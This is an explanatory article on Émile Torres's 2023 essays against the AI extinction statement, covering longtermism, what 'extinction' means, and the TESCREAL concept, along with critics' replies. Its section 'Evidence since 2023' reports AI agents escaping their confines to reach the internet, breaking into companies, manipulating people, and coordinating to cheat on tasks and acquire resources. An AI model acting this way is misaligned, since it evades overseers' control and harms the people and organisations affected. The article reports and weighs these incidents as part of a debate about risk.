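# Émile P. Torres's 2023 essays on AI extinction warnings and their longtermist funders

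## The 2023 extinction statement and the essays against it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of June the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who had once written such warnings, had published three essays against them, one in the online magazine Salon and two in Truthdig, a progressive news site. Torres argued that many of the people who fear "extinction" use the word in an unusual sense. Torres also argued that a single family of ideologies is behind both the race to build very powerful AI and the alarm about that race, and that believers in those ideologies fund much of the alarm.

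The statement carried weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, a former president of Estonia, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* put the number of signatories in the hundreds.

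The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted to draw attention to AI risk more than to promote any particular policy. In its preamble to the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and it presented the statement as a way to open up discussion. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, expresses the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can hold in public without embarrassment.

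An earlier appeal that spring had asked for much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they refused. Kahn (2023) reported the first wave of signatories on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the count on the institute's page has since reached 31,810. The letter discusses propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but does not use the word "extinction". The CAIS statement two months later made neither demand and, of the possible harms from AI, named only extinction.

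Journalists took "extinction" in its plain meaning. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*, told Australian readers that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) led with the executives. Criticism appeared the next day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questions the focus on extinction and warns that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to gain power from the technology. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) quotes a CNN report that "AI could lead to human extinction" and replies that some notable signatories do not mean by "extinction" what most readers would. Torres also concedes that not everyone who signed shares the ideology the essay attacks.

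### Torres, Gebru and the essays of 2023

Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, says they were an active member of the movement they now oppose from 2009 to 2019. Torres (2019), in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that if researchers did not learn to control such a system before building the first one, "the default outcome could be total human annihilation". Torres seems to have kept this fear after their active membership ended, since they wrote in June 2023 that they had recently changed their mind about it. A month earlier, Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) introduced Torres as someone who had "recently become a prominent public critic".

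The Nation's *Émile Torres* (2026) describes Torres as a philosopher and intellectual historian with four books, the latest a history of ideas about human extinction. Torres also cites a survey that ranks them sixth among contributors to the literature on existential risk. For that survey, *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, FJehn (2023) counted papers per author in a database that a machine-learning system fills and volunteers check, and ignored citations. Several commenters thought the method too crude to show much. One counted fewer than twelve papers by Torres, but FJehn replied that Torres's own website listed fifteen up to 2020 alone. Torres knew the field from the inside on either count, though that does not make their reading of other people's motives correct.

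Torres developed much of the argument with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who came to it from work on algorithmic bias, the ways in which automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. According to Truthdig's page for the pair's July 2023 online event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru co-founded the group Black in AI and in 2021 founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter the influence of large technology companies on the field. She also co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of ever-larger language models that is the first work cited in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter.

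Torres and Gebru together wrote the paper for which Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, a name for seven overlapping movements. It was still unpublished when the June essays appeared; the journal First Monday later carried it. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* the two trace the ideas behind the AI race to the British and American eugenics of the twentieth century, and Torres's writing for Truthdig in 2023 began with that subject too. The relevant pieces of the year, with dates from Truthdig's own listings where they appeared there, run as follows:

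- **20 January:** Truthdig opens the series "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas". Its instalments up to May connect older eugenics with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and with longtermism.
- **11 June:** In Salon, Torres distinguishes several kinds of extinction and asks which of them the signatories' milieu wants to prevent.
- **15 June:** In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres goes through the seven movements one by one and presents them as the common source of AI enthusiasm and AI dread.
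- **30 June:** In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres separates the popular from the technical meaning of "existential risk" and doubts that an AI could kill everyone.
- **9 November:** Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* is a catalogue of scandals in effective altruism, beginning with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury had just convicted of fraud.
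- **14 December:** In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argues that the people who want to speed AI up and the people who want to slow it down hope for nearly the same future.

Torres makes the argument about AI and extinction in the three June essays. These essays rely on terms that Torres's opponents largely invented, and much of the dispute is over what those terms commit a person to.

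### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Torres quotes OpenAI's slightly different stated aim of building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Torres often uses "AGI" for both in the 2023 essays, but the extinction scenarios mostly require superintelligence, because an AI only as capable as a person would have trouble killing everyone.

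An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. In Salon, Torres retells the standard example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone, without malice, because human bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips. Torres had earlier given their own example, reported by Futurism, of a superintelligence that is told to establish world peace and launches every nuclear weapon on the planet, because a world without people has no wars. In both examples, the machine does exactly what its makers asked for. People in the field of AI safety look for ways to prevent such outcomes, and many believe they are in a race because companies may build AGI before anyone knows how to give it the right goals.

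Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2009 with a focus on global poverty and later took up animal welfare. Many of its leading figures and funders then moved towards longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres sets out the reasoning in the December essay for Truthdig. If humanity survives the next century or so, it will probably spread into space, and the universe will stay habitable for trillions of years. Most of the people who could ever exist would therefore live in the far future. Anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should then work for those future people, which includes making sure they come to exist. Many philosophers do not accept this last step, because it is not obvious that a person who never comes into existence has lost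 anything.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and, in the more ambitious versions, the need for a biological body. A being changed enough to greatly exceed present human capacities would be a posthuman. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the whole bundle. It also explains the large population figures in this literature, since most of the future people counted are minds running as software.

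In everyday use, "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction. Bostrom introduced the technical sense in 2002. In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", he defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. Permanent stagnation would qualify, even if nobody died. A nuclear war might not. In the 30 June essay for Truthdig, Torres cites an estimate that three billion people would survive one between the United States and Russia, enough to rebuild. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what makes a future desirable. Torres interprets an existential risk as anything that would prevent a posthuman civilisation from spreading across the universe. Bostrom's writing in praise of such a civilisation makes this a natural reading, but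 it is narrower than his formal definition, which mentions neither a posthuman civilisation nor *Homo sapiens*.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

In the 15 June essay, Torres quotes a calculation from the same 2013 paper that is the clearest example of the way of thinking they attack. The calculation uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom estimates that the future could hold at least 10^52 human lives (a 1 followed by 52 zeros), counting people who exist as software. He then supposes that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point.

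The sum goes like this:

- Expected future lives: 10^52 × 10^-2 = 10^50.
- Reduction in risk: 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.
- Expected lives gained: 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30.

Bostrom concludes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives. The product of his own numbers is ten billion times larger.

A reader of the paper asked about the mismatch in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a thread on the main EA discussion forum, and a respondent checked the multiplication and agreed that Bostrom had understated his result. The paper contains the sentence as Torres quotes it but does not show the intermediate steps, so any explanation of the error is a guess. A single missing "billion" would account for a factor of 10^9, which is close to the discrepancy but smaller. Bostrom's more cautious calculation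 in the same paper is correct. It multiplies 10^16 future lives, all of them on Earth, by a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, to get a hundred million lives.

The slip hardly affects the dispute. It works against Bostrom's own case, and Torres's paraphrase, that such a tiny reduction in risk would be the moral equivalent of saving "billions and billions" of existing lives, holds for either figure. The conclusion depends on three assumptions that the arithmetic cannot establish. The first is that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. The second is that probabilities as small as 10^-20 can be multiplied like any others. The third is that somebody can know that a given project lowers the risk by that tiny amount rather than raises it. If all three hold, people now alive barely count in the calculation, because eight billion deaths are less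 than one part in 10^40 of the 10^50 expected lives at stake.

Torres rejects the first assumption, asking in the 30 June essay "Who cares" whether 10^58 digital people (a larger estimate of Bostrom's) exist or not. But nobody needed Bostrom's numbers to sign the CAIS statement. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Torres accepts the principle, though not the probability. They write in Truthdig that "of course you should" care whether AGI might cause extinction in the ordinary sense, then discuss whether such a thing could plausibly happen.

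## What "extinction" means, and whether AI could cause it

In the Salon essay of 11 June 2023, Torres leaves probability aside and asks what the people behind the warnings want to prevent. Torres counts at least six things that "human extinction" could mean and uses three of them:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever and leaves no successors.
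- Normative extinction: humanity has successors, but they lack something that the person judging considers very important.

A successor is anything that comes after us, so an AI that kills everyone counts as one. The definitions sort the scenarios in the dispute like this:

| Scenario | Terminal? | Final? | Normative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced posthumans appear, and the last ordinary humans later die out | Yes | No | No, if the posthumans have what matters |
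| Conscious machines take over, and people dwindle to none | Yes | No | No, for anyone who thinks consciousness is enough |
| A paperclip-making AI kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | Yes | Yes | No, since there are no successors |

*Homo sapiens* disappears in every row. Torres claims that longtermists and transhumanists object only to the paperclip AI and the empty planet, and that many of them would welcome the enhanced posthumans or the conscious machines.

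The entries in the "normative" column depend on who is judging. Torres asks readers to imagine a world just like ours in which people write poetry and drink in bars but have no inner experience. Most people in the milieu would call that world worthless, Torres says, so for them leaving unconscious machines as successors would be no better than leaving none. But a reader who thinks being human matters in itself could also enter "yes" for conscious machines.

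### What the quotations support

Torres reasons that longtermists want humanity to fulfil its potential across the universe. Biological bodies would not survive the journey, so the travellers would have to be posthumans, probably digital ones. Once those exist, *Homo sapiens* would have no further role, and its disappearance would be no great loss. Torres supports this inference with quotations from five people, though some of the quotations are stronger evidence than others.

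Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that preserving humanity for ever as it is now "may also squander our legacy". Bostrom writes that permanently closing off any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Torres was right to point out these views, which few newspaper readers in May 2023 would have expected from leading writers on extinction. But both sentences are about ruling out an option for all time, and neither implies that people who decline to change should die out, or that it wouldn't matter if they did. Torres allows that posthumans might live alongside "legacy humans", perhaps keeping them in pens or as pets.

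In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacement, concluding that "we should engineer our extinction" to free the planet's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds whatever traits they choose, a condition that Salon left out but that Torres's later Truthdig essay, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, includes in a longer quotation. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replying to other examples of Torres's, points out that repugnant thought experiments are common throughout analytic ethics. That defence doesn't fit Shiller very well, because he endorses his conclusion. Still, he is one philosopher, and Torres does not show that Ord or Bostrom agrees with him.

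The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a century left. Salon prints the line beside a discussion of his book *Mind Children*, but Truthdig traces it to a 1989 article. Salon also quotes Google co-founder Larry Page directly as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but the wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's paraphrase of Page's position in the 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The paraphrase may well be fair.

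A larger problem with citing Page is that he reportedly worried "AI paranoia" would delay the digital future, so he opposed the kind of warning that CAIS later issued. His views show that a very powerful person welcomed machine successors, but they are poor evidence about the people he considered paranoid.

### Successors and the living

Accepting successors in principle is different from being indifferent to the deaths of people now alive. In a later paper for the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early, unwilling death. Holders of "equivalence views", including Torres, think extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is. They would not consider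 it bad at all if the species ended because everybody freely chose not to have children. Holders of "further-loss views", including longtermists, think that Being Extinct is also a loss, and many longtermists think it is an enormous one.

A longtermist therefore counts all eight billion deaths, plus the loss of the future people who would never exist. In Salon, Torres writes that if a misaligned AI killed everyone next year, "the great tragedy" for this community would be the absence of those future people. That accurately describes how many longtermists weigh the two losses, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to the deaths.

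The weighting can still matter in practice. Torres reports in the 30 June Truthdig essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, had argued for risking nuclear war to prevent AGI. Asked how many people could be allowed to die for this, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors to reproduce and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". His argument didn't depend on that future, since on the estimate that Torres uses, the war would kill about five billion people, while a 95 per cent chance of AI killing eight billion comes to 7.6 billion expected deaths. But he set his limit by what the species would need for its future, which is the best evidence in either essay that the unusual definition could change what somebody is willing to do.

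The definitions of extinction barely differ when applied to the danger named in the CAIS statement. A misaligned AI that kills everyone is a mass killing on the ordinary view, terminal extinction for anyone attached to *Homo sapiens*, and normative extinction for a longtermist if the AI would replace us with nothing of value. Torres makes the same point about the paperclip machine. People who disagree about posthumans can therefore all want to prevent this kind of extinction.

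The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after it appeared he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and he thought that matching the effort spent on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and resolved not to sign group statements again.

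Geoffrey Hinton meant "extinction" literally. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Most of the victims would be people already alive. The mathematician Tim Gowers, who joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026, also counts people alive today. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is today's population divided by a thousand and includes no digital people.

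### Could an AI kill everyone?

In the Truthdig essay of 30 June, Torres dismisses existential risk in Bostrom's technical sense because they see the utopia at stake as a narrow Western vision that would leave out most of humanity. Torres does care about extinction in the everyday sense, but finds "no plausible account" of how an AGI could cause it, and notes that it would have to reach even people in the Amazon rainforest, northern Siberia and Antarctica. The scenarios Torres quotes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky involve engineered germs and self-replicating machines. Torres thinks these sound like madness and lack the extraordinary evidence that an extraordinary claim requires.

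Torres considers two defences. One begins with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. A Neanderthal brought to the present could not understand an aeroplane, and people may be equally unable to understand what a superintelligence could build. Torres replies that an appeal to magic can support any outcome, so nobody has grounds for saying whether the AI would destroy us.

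Advocates answer that an outcome can be predictable even when the method is not. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't say which moves will beat them, but can be fairly sure of losing. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the board game Go to show how large the gap between players can become. They write that within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

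This is a good reply to the demand for a detailed method, but it doesn't settle the matter, because in chess both sides are trying to win and have equal access to the board. The analogy only works if the AI's goals conflict with human survival and it has enough ways of acting on the world. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, addressed the first condition on the podcast Clearer Thinking. If an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". Torres had anticipated such arguments, describing them as human reasoning about something beyond human understanding, like a dog trying to work out its owner's plans. That is a reason to be less confident in the prediction, but it isn't reassuring.

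By 2025 Torres had a different complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published a detailed scenario of how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe, and Torres dismissed it in a footnote to the bioethics paper as "mostly sci-fi speculation". Torres added that each extra detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true, a trap known as the conjunction fallacy. The point about probability is correct, but combined with the 2023 objection it leaves advocates with almost no acceptable answer, because a claim without a mechanism is treated as an appeal to magic and a detailed mechanism as too specific to be probable. Their claim doesn't depend on any single story, since the chance that some route to extinction exists is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one, and usually higher.

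The other defence Torres considers is expected value, the argument that extinction deserves attention even if it is extremely unlikely, because the loss would be so great. Torres compares this to being told that the universe will explode the next time you sneeze. The warning is ridiculous, but the stakes are so high that multiplying them by any probability above zero could give you a reason never to sneeze again. In a similar thought experiment, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but by the same calculation you should pay him.

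This objection is strong against Bostrom's calculation, which uses reductions in risk of 10^-20, but it doesn't apply to most of the people who warn about AI, because their probabilities are not tiny. Torres cites Ord's estimate of about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95 per cent. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A departing safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

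These estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and they don't all cover the same outcomes. Ord's and the survey's include catastrophes that leave people alive. Hinton has also said that the "existential threat" is above 50 per cent, so even one expert's figure can vary widely. Torres could fairly ask what justifies 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, but that is an argument about evidence, and Pascal's mugging has no bearing on it.

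### Evidence since 2023

AI systems have become much more capable since Torres wrote, and advocates now cite events as well as arguments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an update one year after the book of that name, lists several from 2026. By March, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, AI agents escaped their confines inside OpenAI and reached the internet. By July, agents were breaking into other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic they manipulated people. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

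These incidents bear on two steps in the argument, both of which a sceptic could treat as speculation in 2023. Theorists had long predicted that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and self-preservation. Agents have now gone after resources that nobody meant them to have. It is also now hard to maintain that an AI could not act outside the limits its makers set.

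None of this shows that an AI could kill everyone. An AI that can break into a company's computers may still have no way to kill the people at a research station in Antarctica, and the missing steps are the physical ones that Torres asked about. Evidence that AI can program for hours unaided suggests how soon superintelligence might arrive, but not what it would do. Surveys, resignations and open letters show how worried informed people are, which is a reason to look at the arguments, but they don't explain how AI could cause extinction.

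### How Torres's own view changed

In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls being "mortified" around 2006 by the futurist Ray Kurzweil's vision of machine intelligence, and wondering whether people should develop such technologies at all. Kurzweil's work then persuaded Torres that the technology was inevitable. Torres came to embrace it and later worked as a research assistant on one of Kurzweil's books, but now rejects the idea that it is inevitable.

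In the 2019 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres called an AI arms race "profoundly foolish" because it could be fatal to the whole species. On 31 August 2022 the Washington Post published Torres's *How AI (Artificial Intelligence) could accidentally extinguish humankind*. Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, quotes Torres's demand in that article that AI research "must slow down, or even pause", and that governments impose the decision if researchers would not make it. Torres's article appeared almost seven months before the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in its letter.

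Ten months after the Post article, Torres told Truthdig readers that they had found the case for an AI apocalypse "somewhat convincing" but had "recently changed [their] tune", citing the lack of a believable mechanism. Their view changed even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared between the two pieces. In the 2025 bioethics paper, they were still "quite skeptical" of the doomers' position.

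By late 2026, Torres worried most that the AI companies would succeed. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres attributes to the companies the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Torres's own firmest prediction of extinction is that a superintelligence "aligned" with the worldview Torres opposes would "almost certainly" mean the end of our biological species. Torres also calls extinction the "likely outcome" if the companies succeed in building one.

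### Pro-extinctionism and "AI successionism"

Torres calls the attitude behind that danger pro-extinctionism. The bioethics paper uses the term fairly strictly, for the view that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Shiller holds this view, as do some philosophers who think there is too much suffering in human life. Torres had already used the word more broadly in *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, to include people who would let AI take our place whether or not the rest of us agreed. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for instance, holds that machines may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" the succession.

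Torres has since criticised more targets. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel then said yes, but explained that he wanted people to be radically transformed. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) goes further and describes the traditional aims of AI safety research as "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres reasons that the field exists to prevent existential catastrophe, that an existential catastrophe is any failure to reach a posthuman utopia, and that an "aligned" AI is therefore one that delivers the utopia. This argument relies on Torres's narrow reading of Bostrom's definition, and it fits awkwardly with what some of these researchers now want. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, though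 Arc magazine notes, citing Torres's review of their book, that they think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable.

In 2026 several writers began to discuss "AI successionists", people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term covers only half of the problem. Successionists want separate machines to displace us. Many transhumanists dislike that idea and want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist, since ordinary humans disappear either way.

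Elon Musk may have changed sides in this dispute, if Torres and others read him correctly. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, recounts that Musk once broke with Page over machine successors, and fired an employee of his company xAI for arguing that people should accept being killed by a worthy one. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over control. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to see humans replaced. One social media post is weak evidence of a settled philosophy, but it is much closer to what Torres had alleged than anything quoted from Ord.

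Most of the people Torres has in mind don't say that humanity should die out. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic would probably never say so in public. Torres also distinguishes a "replacement view" from a "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary people live side by side, but argues that coexistence is "totally implausible" because posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and would consume resources they could put to other uses.

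That is a prediction, and people who expect coexistence don't favour extinction just because Torres thinks they are mistaken. It is also much like the doomers' own prediction, since in both, beings far more capable than us want the resources we use, and we don't survive. Torres can point to a difference, since a species can dwindle over generations without a weapon that reaches every continent at once. But an AI that did what coexistence-minded makers wanted would have a reason to protect ordinary people that a misaligned AI would lack. It is hard to see why Torres is so confident that attempted coexistence would end in extinction and so sceptical that misaligned AI would cause it.

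## The claim that seven movements form one ideology

Torres can make one prediction about people as different as Ord, Yudkowsky and Musk because Torres thinks they share a worldview. Torres argues for this in the 15 June 2023 essay for Truthdig and, with Gebru, in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in First Monday in April 2024. Both works claim that seven overlapping movements inspired the race to build AGI and produced the fear that AGI will kill everyone.

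### The seven movements

The letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared. Most of the dates here come from Globaia's guide to the paper.

- **Transhumanism** is the hope of using technology to overcome biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and an organised movement followed in the late 1980s.
- **Extropianism** was the first such movement, a libertarian one centred on the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. Its members expected intelligence, order and lifespans to grow without limit.
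- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that self-improving AI will bring about the "Singularity", after which change becomes too fast for people to understand. Kurzweil expects it in 2045.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, holds that our merged or uploaded descendants will roam the universe and re-engineer space and time.
- **Rationalism** grew up around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members use probability theory and the study of bias to reason better, and many concluded that AI was the most important thing to reason about.
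- **Effective altruism** applies similar calculations to charity and careers.
- **Longtermism** came out of effective altruism and gives the enormous possible population of the future a central place in ethics.

Ozy Brennan, whose reply in Asterisk is the most detailed, considers cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism.

### The grounds for grouping them

The acronym began as shorthand. At Truthdig's live event in July 2023, Torres explained that drafts of the paper had become unmanageable because every mention of Bostrom needed an explanation that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and had co-founded longtermism.

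Overlapping careers like his are one of Torres's four reasons for treating the movements as a bundle. Torres also argues that the movements grew out of one another and no longer have clear boundaries, that they hope for the same posthuman future in space, and that they have links to eugenics.

There is good evidence that the movements overlap and grew out of one another, at least among their founders. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres (2026) traces these connections into the AI companies. Yudkowsky, once an active Extropian, hired Goertzel to work at his Singularity Institute. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky also started the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel, and Torres says DeepMind got its first money from Thiel through the summit.

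Torres's further claim, that nobody can explain the AGI race without all seven movements, is harder to defend. The word "longtermism" dates from 2017, two years after Musk, Altman and others started OpenAI. Torres replies that people held such views before the name existed, which is true, but applying the label to earlier views makes it easy to find longtermism everywhere. Torres also accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits. A company that hoped to sell a substitute for most human labour would have a reason to build AGI even if nobody there had heard of cosmism.

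Torres calls the bundle a secular religion because of the future its movements share, in which posthuman immortality stands in for heaven, frozen bodies await revival, and AGI is either God or a demon. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. A post on the EA Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, argues that Torres and Gebru's own language about the end times echoes theological and ideological disputes of the early to mid twentieth century. Neither comparison bears on whether AGI is dangerous.

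James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected to the concept in June 2023 in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Torres calls the suggestion that it is a conspiracy theory "risible", and complains that Hughes and Sennesh relied on a few social media posts because Torres and Gebru had not yet published anything on the subject. If the charge is that Torres imagines secret plots, Torres has the stronger argument, since the evidence is published books, public mailing lists and open collaborations. But a writer who has drawn that many links can easily start to treat every link as a sign of agreement.

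Hughes and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym two years later, when they discussed its problems and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might look like on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a "libertarian version of transhumanism", which seems to leave room for transhumanists on the left.

### Doomers and accelerationists

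The bundle includes people who publicly disagree with each other. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls developing AI "a moral obligation" and for a time had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Torres groups them together because they differ mainly about how likely disaster is. Both expect that if AGI goes well, it will make people far more intelligent and spread civilisation to other stars.

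Torres's December 2023 essay applies the same reasoning to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. DAIR quotes its conclusion that the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". The 2026 post compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, the best-known effective accelerationist. On Torres's account, Verdon wants superintelligence at once and doesn't mind if it replaces humanity, as long as it is conscious and spreads through space, whereas Yudkowsky wants it only when somebody knows how to give it human values.

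Torres supports the comparison with a remark Yudkowsky made on a podcast. Yudkowsky said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". This is much stronger evidence than the lines from Ord and Bostrom that Torres quoted in Salon. Here a leading doomer accepts, in an imagined forced choice, that the right successors could be worth more than we are. But the remark doesn't show that he thinks anyone faces such a choice, and he has spent years trying to prevent the replacement he does expect.

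Brennan agrees that the two camps share assumptions and imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law, and would need a name for what they have in common. But it would be odd to conclude that it doesn't matter which party wins.

Torres prefers to compare the seven ideologies to places on a large wall map. Up close they are separate, but from across the room they merge into one spot, with Torres and Gebru more than five feet away. The distances depend on what is being mapped, however, and Torres maps hopes for the distant future. On a map of views about what governments should do about AI now, Yudkowsky would be at the opposite edge from Verdon and rather close to Torres, who, as Brennan points out, also supports a moratorium on AI research.

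The difficulty reappears in Torres's most formal statement of the concept, an entry for an Oxford encyclopedia titled *TESCREAL*. Torres summarises the movement's conclusion there as a need to build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it. That fairly describes what several AI companies say they are doing. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop, or Verdon, who is content for the machines to take over.

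### Who counts as a TESCREAList

The Truthdig essay defines a TESCREAList in two ways, first as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle" and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". By 2026 Torres was using the word for people who accept what Torres calls the Silicon Valley worldview. Under this definition, a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create one or more posthuman species.

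The choice matters for a kind of effective altruist Brennan describes, who believes advanced AI is dangerous but rejects transhumanism and extropianism. Suppose she also reads LessWrong and goes to Rationalist meetings.

| Definition | Is she a TESCREAList? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses most or all of the bundle (2023) | No | She accepts effective altruism and perhaps two other parts |
| Has links to more than one part (2023) | Yes | Effective altruism and Rationalism are enough |
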